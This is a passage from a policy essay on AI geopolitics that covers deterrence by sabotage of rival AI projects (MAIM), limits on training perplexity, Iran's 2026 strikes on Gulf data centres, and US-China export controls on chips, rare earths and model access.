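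Developers could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it would comply with any limit on how low perplexity may go. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data.

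Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit barred them from using. A company that later broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a third party judges compliance, and would prefer one that also restricted research on algorithms. Unused algorithmic progress would be more dangerous between hostile states, because a government that had obeyed the limit for years might be only weeks from a superintelligence.

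Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. MAIM does at least specify a consequence, which is sabotage by a rival state. But states cannot measure perplexity by satellite, because an inspector needs the model and a set of test texts that its developer has not seen. States can therefore choose between limiting something they can observe from outside, such as the size of a data centre, and limiting something closer to what they fear, which they can measure only with the rival's cooperation.

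### Hidden computers

Even the size of a data centre may become a poor guide to how advanced the models trained there are. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and often far fewer. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models to the government only above that threshold.

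A state could do that much computing in a fairly ordinary building. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so about 32,000 of them could complete the run in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would need about 45 megawatts, as much as many data centres unrelated to advanced AI. A government could also protect against the bombing of one building by dividing the work among several sites or keeping copies of a finished model elsewhere.

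Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger for recursion than for a single training run. Thousands of AIs doing research around the clock, and running their own experiments, would need much more computing power than one final run. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that protecting a project takes years and money that a state in a race can't spare. This is a good argument about the near future, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve. For the more distant future, the paper proposes AI-assisted verification, which depends on tools that do not yet exist.

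The advice not to protect data centres too heavily follows the same reasoning as the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on companies to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Many of the measures that would stop a terrorist from stealing a model would also stop a foreign agent from sabotaging it.

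### Stopping a rival that will not stop

The threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state even if the sabotage would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), points out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it might as well continue and hope the attack doesn't come. Abecassis made a similar criticism.

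The critical risk formula shows how strong this objection is. Let *G* be what a state would gain by finishing its project instead of stopping, and *L* what sabotage would cost it beyond the cost of stopping. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the state should continue as long as

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sL*, or *s* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 5, the state will continue unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to succeed. If *L* is 50, the threshold falls to 67%.

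Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose a slower method than recursion if that were less likely to provoke an attack. And if it ignored every warning, others would know it was unwilling to stop and could consider "sober next steps". These effects are real, but they deter mainly by making *L* larger, which adds punishment to denial. Relying more on punishment weakens MAIM's main advantage over MAD, because the target can again doubt that the threatener would carry out the threat.

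A delay can still be worth having. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, but diplomats had more time to work on an agreement. In Tan's model of the race, more safety research makes a safe deployment more likely. Sabotage would have that effect only if researchers spent the extra time on safety. A victim repairing its data centres and trying to catch up would more likely spend less time on it.

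The saboteur must also decide whether to admit what it has done. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage deters either way. Elsewhere they recommend gradually stronger attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" and a willingness to go further. Covert methods are the least likely to start a war, but they are also the worst at sending this warning, because the victim may blame its failed training run on a software bug or the wrong country.

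### Attacking a nuclear power

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might act on poor intelligence and attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the aggressor is the state that tries to dominate everyone else, and that officials will see sabotage as legitimate once they understand the danger, much as they came to accept MAD.

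The risk that an attack on data centres leads to war depends on how the targeted government sees it. That government will probably not regard the attack as self-defence, especially if it was training a model for hospitals and banks, or if it believes that its own project was the safe one. It may retaliate against the attacker's data centres, or against other targets if the attacker has few data centres.

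Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports their claim that states attack dangerous projects. But the best-known air strikes on nuclear programmes, by Israel on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and by Israel and the United States on Iran in 2025, all hit countries that had no nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites but decided against it. The states most likely to build a superintelligence already have nuclear weapons, so attacking them would risk nuclear retaliation, a risk Israel did not face when it struck Iraq and Syria.

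The lower steps of the ladder are much safer. States hack one another constantly without going to war, and a government that would never bomb a data centre might well risk sabotaging a training run. Whether it could stay on the lower steps would depend on how well the sabotage worked. If a covert attack failed and the government believed its survival was at stake, it would have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something far more dangerous.

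### The reward for acting early

Arnold fears that MAIM would undermine crisis stability by rewarding whoever strikes first, and imagines each government reasoning, "If they attack, we lose. Therefore, we must attack them first". This resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but in 1958 a first strike could destroy the bombers that would otherwise have retaliated. Destroying a rival's data centres leaves its missiles and most of its hackers untouched. The rival can still sabotage the attacker's project, and then neither would have one. Fear of being attacked is therefore a poor reason to attack first as long as both projects remain vulnerable.

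Governments face pressure to act early mainly because they may lose the chance if they wait. Each month the rival may finish its system, move it somewhere safe or improve its security. If there is a 5% chance of this every month, a government that waits a year for better intelligence has a 46% chance of waiting too long (1 − 0.95¹²), so it will be tempted to act while the evidence is still poor. This is the logic of preventive attack. A secure second strike removes the fear of a surprise attack, but it doesn't reduce this pressure to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

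Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that everyone has more time if rivals can see and sabotage each other's AI projects. If Russia were confident that it could stop an American attempt at recursive AI self-improvement next year, it would have no need to attack this year. This is the best argument for MAIM, and it does not depend on the two sides trusting each other's intentions. It requires monitoring that can detect such an attempt while it can still be stopped, and a means of sabotage that the other side will leave in place for years. Governments would have to build the monitoring system together and refrain from blocking the means of sabotage. States able to agree on that much might be able to agree directly to limit such projects.

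RAND researchers have suggested ways to relieve the pressure without threatening an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes that the United States and China restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies less on the rival's cooperation. Under this strategy, the United States would prepare to withstand whatever an AI-equipped adversary might do. It would make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

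The idea resembles the Soviet plan to ride out a nuclear attack. A state that could live with coming second would have less reason to race, and less reason to bomb a rival that was ahead. How much preparation would help depends on how decisive the rival's lead is. It could be enough against a rival with somewhat better drones and hackers, but it might not help at all against the superintelligence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind, which could disarm a nuclear power. A government that believed in that danger would still look for a way to stop the project.

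## Iran's strikes and threats against data centres in the Gulf

Bombing a data centre is the last resort under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Iran bombed several in 2026 as part of its war with the United States and Israel, not to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to banks, governments and AI companies. Hackers had attacked data centres for decades, but physical attacks were new that year, according to CNN's reporting in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026).

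### Drones in March, missiles in July

The American and Israeli bombing of Iran began on 28 February. A day later, Iran launched swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf, as the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Before dawn, drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and knocking out banking apps, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Drones also damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. Most reports date this to March, but CNN dates it to 30 April. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports strikes on Bahrain in both March and April, which may explain the difference.

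Iran also publicly threatened other targets. In March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of its armed forces, declared sites linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The IRGC also published a list of 29 sites, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In April the armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. It included a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

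A ceasefire in April halted the fighting until July, when President Trump declared the ceasefire "over". On 21 July, after ten nights of American strikes, the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (*Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images later showed extensive damage to the site, but the IRGC is the only source for which weapons it used and for the claim that this strike destroyed the site.

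The United States also attacked an Iranian data centre. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centres hit by either side.

### Iran's reasons

Iran gave two reasons for the July strike. The IRGC said it was retaliating for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In a Telegram post that CNN cited, Iran said it had hit Amazon again because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

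The second reason has some basis. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the opening campaign. This does not establish that military work ran in the buildings Iran hit, since a cloud company can place a customer's work in many countries. The claim about those buildings rests on Iran's word. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" marking military data, and that one building can serve both military and civilian users.

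Iran also had political and economic reasons to pick these targets. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips. G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, was one of only two non-American firms on the Iranian list. Data centres are also large, expensive and easy to hit with cheap drones.

### Lost data and a redesigned campus

AWS told customers to move their data elsewhere, and in mid-September the Journal found the damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain still mostly offline. On 15 September the company said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, or recover data that customers had stored only in the affected region, according to the AFP report in Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

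Cloud companies normally guard against such losses by keeping copies in separate "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres. If a fire or a cut cable disables one zone, another takes over. But an enemy can attack several zones in the same campaign. AWS said the damage had exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand".

The attacks also unsettled plans for the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. Officials had said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. In September the Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. The Russian business agency ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had paused its plans after the damage to similar sites. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. Both accounts may be true,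 because OpenAI could delay a lease without leaving the country.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. It will probably spread most of the data centres around the country instead of filling a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering putting some underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new designs include interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. The first phase is expected to go ahead at its current site, with more protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

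Dispersing data centres may do more good than reinforcing them with concrete. Suppose Iran fires ten missiles, the defences have an 80% chance of stopping each one, and a single hit disables a site. If everything is at one site, the chance of losing it all is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If there are ten equally well-defended sites and Iran fires one missile at each, it will disable two on average, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten million. But the UAE would need air defences at ten places, and interceptors are scarce in a long war.

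Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to protect them from bombs. Insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not cover certain risks.

Even so, the industry has not abandoned the Gulf. Speakers at a forum in June predicted that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In September, Microsoft promised to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the Middle East by 2030, China's Global Times reported (文, 2026, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*).

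### The threats of October and November

By October Iran was threatening data centres to deter a new attack. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, gave the warning on Iranian state television, according to PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), published on 12 October. Later that month Iranian officials told Reuters that Iran could also cut undersea internet cables in the Gulf and block repairs. Outages could last for months, but ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026) reports that the effect on the rest of the world would be limited.

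Rezaei repeated the threat in a CNN interview reported on 30 November. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted a crisis worse than the 1929 crash if the United States resumed its attacks. He also said Iran was preparing to break the American naval blockade, according to *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* (Hürriyet Daily News).

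Only Rezaei makes this prediction, and it is hard to believe. The first phase of Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion, less than 0.1% of the value of American shares. Destroying it could still frighten investors who had bet on AI, and share prices might fall by much more than the direct loss. But TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* is probably right that an attack on the roughly 115 data centres in the six Gulf monarchies would damage the region's economies without bringing down the American one.

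### Punishment, denial and compellence

The United States was already bombing Iran in March and July, so if Iran struck the data centres to make the attackers stop, it was attempting compellence. Rezaei's later threats were deterrence, because Iran would carry them out only if the United States attacked again. Both the strikes and the threats relied mainly on punishment through economic losses for the United States and its partners.

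Iran's claim about military intelligence suggests denial instead. If American commanders needed the computers in Bahrain to choose targets, destroying those computers would make the bombing less effective. There is little sign that the bombing became less effective. AWS services in the region had been disrupted for months before the July strike, and the armed forces could presumably move their work to another region, as other customers did.

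The strikes lacked much of what Schelling thought compellence required. The IRGC explained why it had attacked, but its reported explanations included no terms on which it would stop. They also implied different remedies. Amazon could in principle give up its Pentagon contracts, but it could not control whether American aircraft bombed a nuclear plant, so it had little reason to think a concession would protect its buildings.

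Iran's pressure fell on three groups, which could offer different things:

| Under pressure | What it could concede | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | End its strikes or lift the blockade | Accepted a ceasefire in April, resumed strikes in July and kept up the blockade |
| Gulf governments | Press Washington to hold back, or loosen ties with American companies | The UAE began redesigning its campus but kept its American partners |
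| Technology companies | Stop military work or leave the region | AWS moved customers, OpenAI delayed its lease and Microsoft promised new investment |

Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London, thinks Rezaei was also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, so that they would urge Washington not to attack. This is the most plausible way for the threat to work, since those governments have far more to lose than the United States if Iran carries it out. Responsible Statecraft reports that Gulf states had privately signalled concern about the war, but this did not prevent the strikes in July.

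Any change in American policy is hard to attribute to the data centre attacks, because Iran was also attacking refineries and oil exports before the April ceasefire, and those attacks probably mattered more. On 29 November Trump said that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had formed a stable government. Rezaei's October warning may also have influenced him, though the reason he gave was Israeli politics. Outsiders cannot tell, which is the usual difficulty in judging deterrence. Trump's statement was also not much of a commitment. The day before the February strikes, he said he had not decided whether to attack, although he had already given the order.

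The clearest changes were in where companies and governments planned to build data centres, how they would protect them and what they would pay for insurance. These changes are costly, but they are not concessions to Iran. A dispersed and well-defended campus would give Iran less to threaten.

### Data centres as hostages

During the Cold War, each superpower held the other's cities hostage. Iran, a much weaker state than the United States, cannot threaten American cities in that way, but American companies have put valuable AI infrastructure within range of its drones, and Iran was using it as a hostage. In *伊朗威胁要打美AI数据中心* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster 央视网 reports Rezaei's claim that Iran could cripple the American economy without striking American soil.

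Iran can use a data centre as a hostage only while it is intact. Once it had wrecked the sites in Bahrain, it could no longer gain anything by offering to spare them. But the attacks made its threats against other sites more credible, including Stargate UAE, which it has so far threatened but not attacked.

The data centres' location also makes the threat to attack them more believable. An attack on a data centre in Bahrain may kill few people, and possibly no Americans. The United States would have to decide how much to risk for a company's property in another country, a smaller version of de Gaulle's question about whether it would risk New York to defend Paris. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told CNN that the attacks raise the question of how far the United States will go to defend such sites.

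However, most of the data-centre capacity that Iran could threaten does not exist yet. Stargate UAE was due to open its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, in 2026. Companies can still build the rest elsewhere. Doing so would reduce Iran's leverage over Washington, but it would also hurt the Gulf states that Iran hoped would plead its case.

### What this means for sabotaging an AI project

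The attacks confirm part of the argument for MAIM by showing that a state with far less money and technology than its enemy can use drones and missiles to put large data centres out of action for months. They also support a criticism of MAIM, because the UAE responded by planning to disperse and bury its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave such sites exposed enough for sabotage to remain possible, but a government that has just seen its neighbour's data centres attacked is unlikely to do so.

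The case is much weaker evidence about whether a great power would bomb a rival's frontier AI project. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether to start a war. It struck commercial sites in the UAE and Bahrain, third countries without nuclear weapons, rather than an advanced training centre in the United States or China during peacetime.

Iran also needed to know only where the buildings were and who owned them, whereas MAIM requires intelligence about a rival's progress. Knocking out a bank's cloud service is weak evidence of how long an attack would delay AI research, since a developer with computers in several countries could continue elsewhere.

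The Abu Dhabi campus could make the two cases more alike. OpenAI's planned share, a fifth of the campus, would use one gigawatt, more than twenty times the 45 megawatts in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. At the same efficiency, it could finish that run in about four days. If a leading developer trained its best models there, a frontier AI project would be within range of Iran's drones.

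## Withholding chips, minerals and models

Iran needed drones and missiles to take computing power away from banks and governments in the Gulf. The United States can stop a country from acquiring computing power by refusing an export licence, because nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without American technology. China can respond by holding back rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, jet engines and radar. Both governments used these controls in 2025.

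### Hubs and chokepoints

Networks of trade and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs that others already use. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries, a practice they call weaponised interdependence. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has done both with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. As Lawfare recounts, the US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

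The government also needs laws and agencies that let it order companies to cut off another country. Farrell and Newman found that Washington could obtain information from internet companies but had no domestic institutions for making them shut another country out.

*Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) describes several hubs in the chip industry. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell nearly all the software for designing advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing. The United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which covers every modern chip. China's chokepoint is rare earth processing, where it has about 90% of the world's capacity. Chatham House's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's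 military primacy* (2025) points out that the F-35 fighter depends on one of these metals, dysprosium, to keep its electric motors working at high temperatures.

When the United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in 2022, it did not say what China could do to get the controls lifted. It wanted China to have fewer advanced chips regardless of how China behaved. That was closer to disarming a rival than to coercing it, since coercion requires an offer to stop if the target complies. In 2025 Washington began using the controls in negotiations.

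### The exchanges of 2025

In April the two governments raised tariffs until the United States was charging 145% on Chinese goods and China 125% on American ones. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The United States restricted sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

Negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to cut the new tariffs for 90 days, but the dispute over technology soon resumed. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, trace this to an American warning that companies anywhere in the world would break US rules by using Huawei's chips. China tightened its rare-earth licensing, and factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production lines. Liu reports in *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks* that Washington retaliated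 by cutting off China's access to chip-design software.

The two sides settled this round by trading concessions on their controls. After talks in London in June, China approved more rare-earth exports, and the United States restored access to the software and let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States rose 660% in a month.

The largest clash began on 29 September, when the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended US export restrictions to any company at least half owned by one already on the country's restricted lists. Huawei, for example, could no longer buy American technology through a subsidiary that was not on the lists.

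China replied on 9 October with a package that included MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Under the notice, a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. For a component worth $10,000, $10 of rare earths would be enough. China would normally refuse military buyers, and would decide case by case on advanced chips and on AI research with potential military uses. This was the first time China had applied export controls to trade between other countries, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains. China was copying a power the United States had used against Chinese companies for years.

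The next day President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and new controls on software from 1 November. He suggested he might still soften the threat, saying "That's why I made it Nov. 1" (OPB, *Trump threatens tech export limits, new 100% tariff on Chinese imports*, 2025). China put off an American request for a phone call, according to a Deccan Herald timeline, and told him to withdraw the threat. On 30 October, two days before the deadline, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea.

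### Who gave way

The American version of the terms is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025):

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New export controls | Suspended the October rare-earth controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| Tariffs | Suspended retaliatory tariffs announced since March | Cut tariffs linked to fentanyl by 10 percentage points and kept higher ones suspended |
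| Other terms | Buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028, restrict fentanyl ingredients and end investigations of American chip companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and extend some tariff exemptions |

The White House called the deal "a massive victory". China made more of the promises on this list, but several only undid its own retaliation. Each side shelved the export controls it had introduced in the previous five weeks.

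China probably gained more from that part of the exchange. The Affiliates Rule was already in force, so making Washington suspend it was compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence. The Wire China (2025) reports that the rare-earth restrictions "forced Washington to delay a major export control expansion". It is less clear that Trump's tariff threat worked. China suspended its controls, but only in a deal that also suspended the rule it was retaliating against, and it might have accepted that deal without the threat.

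Neither government repealed the laws behind its controls. Natalucci and Rebucci compare this to keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch them.

### Brinkmanship or economic pressure

The autumn dispute looked like brinkmanship in some ways. Both governments raised the pressure in steps, risked harm to their own economies, and left time to retreat. China's rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, a month after Trump's tariff. By comparison, Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba gave Moscow about two days' notice.

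Most of the harm, however, was predictable and under government control. A factory without magnets stops because an official has withheld a licence, and it can restart once the official grants one. In Schelling's brinkmanship, by contrast, each step raises the chance of a disaster that nobody chooses. The trade dispute was more like his example of a landlord who turns off the water and waits for the tenant to leave.

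In such a contest, endurance matters more than willingness to take risks. Suppose each side values winning at 20 units more than conceding, and the dispute causes one side to lose 2 units a week and the other 1. The first side should hold out for at most ten weeks, and the second for at most twenty. A stockpile of magnets or chips can change the result by reducing a side's weekly losses, without changing what either side wants.

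Neither government controlled the financial markets. On 9 April 2025, after American shares, bonds and the dollar had all fallen sharply, Trump paused the latest tariffs on every country except China. The sell-off came closest to a threat that leaves something to chance, because nobody had ordered it or knew how far prices would fall. However, Trump could change the policy in response, which a leader cannot do with a missile that has already been launched.

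Natalucci and Rebucci call the new situation "economic MAD" and describe China's rare earths as a second-strike capability. The comparison is right about retaliation, because American chip controls don't damage Chinese refineries, so China can still retaliate. But China and the United States used their export controls on each other repeatedly and learned from the results, which the superpowers never did with nuclear weapons. Natalucci and Rebucci also tested their theory mainly against the events of 2025, which they already knew about. The truce's survival through 2026 is better evidence, though the truce may have lasted partly because leaders wanted calm before their summits.

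### The truce and the chip trade in 2026

Trump later allowed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. In January 2026 the United States began to review export applications case by case, and it collected 25% of each sale, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that very few chips had arrived despite the licences, and that both Washington and Beijing were still scrutinising the trade.

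Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. If they cost $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough to complete the earlier example's 90-day training run in about five weeks. In mid-November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not say why or for how long. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, but they may not have been the reason.

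This uncertainty weakens American leverage. A threat to withhold chips works only if the buyer believes that complying will secure its supply. A Chinese company that has seen the rules change several times in two years has little reason to believe that.

The wider truce has lasted. On 9 November China extended its waivers for certain critical minerals until 10 January 2027 (Reuters, *China extends US trade truce by two months*, 2026). The United States also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in China's Global Times. The two governments have also discussed a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. American courts have ruled against the tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the administration has said it will replace them under another law. Farrell and Newman's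 point about domestic institutions applies here, because a president who threatens a tariff needs the legal authority to impose it.

### Terms for countries without a chokepoint

Most countries have nothing like China's rare earths with which to retaliate. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Eighteen countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit.
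- **Most other countries.** India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and many others could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. They could get more if their governments or companies accepted American security conditions.
- **Countries under US arms embargoes.** China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others could buy none.

The middle tier's basic allowance of 50,000 chips was small by the standards of the leading developers. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, that many chips would use 70 megawatts. The 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi could power about 70 times as many.

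The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration then bargained with countries one at a time.

The Emirates had started making concessions for access before the rule. G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, removed Huawei equipment and gave up Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. They also agreed to bring their security rules closer to American ones to prevent chips from being diverted to China. That November the Commerce Department approved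 the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

It is debatable whether this was coercion. The United States did not threaten to take away anything the Emirates already had, and both sides wanted the deal. But no other supplier could offer as many chips of that quality, so refusing American terms would have left the Emirates behind in AI. The Emirates also had money and cheap energy to offer, which gave them more bargaining power than a poorer country would have had.

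Separate deals let Washington ask each country for whatever that country can best provide. Under the tiers, a government at least knew what it had to do to get more chips. A government negotiating alone has to worry that a second demand will follow the first, as does the target in Schelling's example of a demand for a one-mile retreat.

### Refusing access to models and cloud services

A government could also withhold AI models. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. Most customers use a model over the internet without receiving its weights. That access is easier to end than the use of chips, which keep working after delivery.

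There appears to be no well-documented case of a government cutting off another state's access to a frontier model to extract a concession. The closest cases involve restrictions that companies set themselves or cutoffs of more ordinary cloud services.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are mostly owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. It cited legal and security risks and named no concession that would end the ban. The same month, Microsoft enforced its terms of service by disabling some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

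Governments had more influence in two other cases. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him over the court's pursuit of Israeli leaders. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Neither case involved a frontier model, but a government could use the same kind of sanctions to block access to one.

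The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. Its decision shows how using such leverage even once, against one person, can lead an institution to switch suppliers.

### Leverage that wears out

Export controls become less effective with use, because they give the target a reason to stockpile and find substitutes. Suppose a country's dependence on a supplier would normally shrink by 5% a year, but shrinks by 20% a year after a cut-off. After five years, 77% of the dependence would remain without a cut-off and 33% with one.

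Even a threat can push countries to look for other suppliers. China suspended its October controls before the rules for foreign-made goods took effect, but Kelly and Hirson think the announcement revived efforts by the G7 group of rich democracies to find other sources of minerals. They see a weakness in the truce because it depends on each side's ability to hurt the other, and each is trying to end its own vulnerability.

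The West's hold on chips and China's hold on rare earths may not last equally long. Natalucci and Rebucci cite estimates that China is five to ten years from making its own advanced design software or chip-printing machines, and that the West is at least five years from processing enough rare earths. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to close the rare earth gap in 18 to 24 months. That looks optimistic, because UTS (2025), an Australian university, points out that Western dependence has barely fallen since China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010. Chips become obsolete much faster than rare earths, and China already has substitute chips that are good enough for many purposes.

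Models are even easier to replace. A country that lost access to an American model could download a Chinese open-weight one. By Epoch AI's estimate, this would put it only about four months behind. Nobody can recall a model once a user has downloaded it, but the country would still need chips to run it, so the United States would keep some leverage through hardware.

American companies are downloading Chinese models too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model he called fast and cheap. If the US government decided this dependence was dangerous, it could bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models as an alternative.

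A hidden flaw in a Chinese model could be a serious security problem, but China would find it difficult to use American companies' dependence on its models for coercion. It cannot switch off a copy running on a company's own computers. It could stop its developers from publishing new versions, and companies that relied on the old ones would gradually fall behind unless they switched to another supplier.

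## Whether a state far ahead in AI could blackmail weaker states by force

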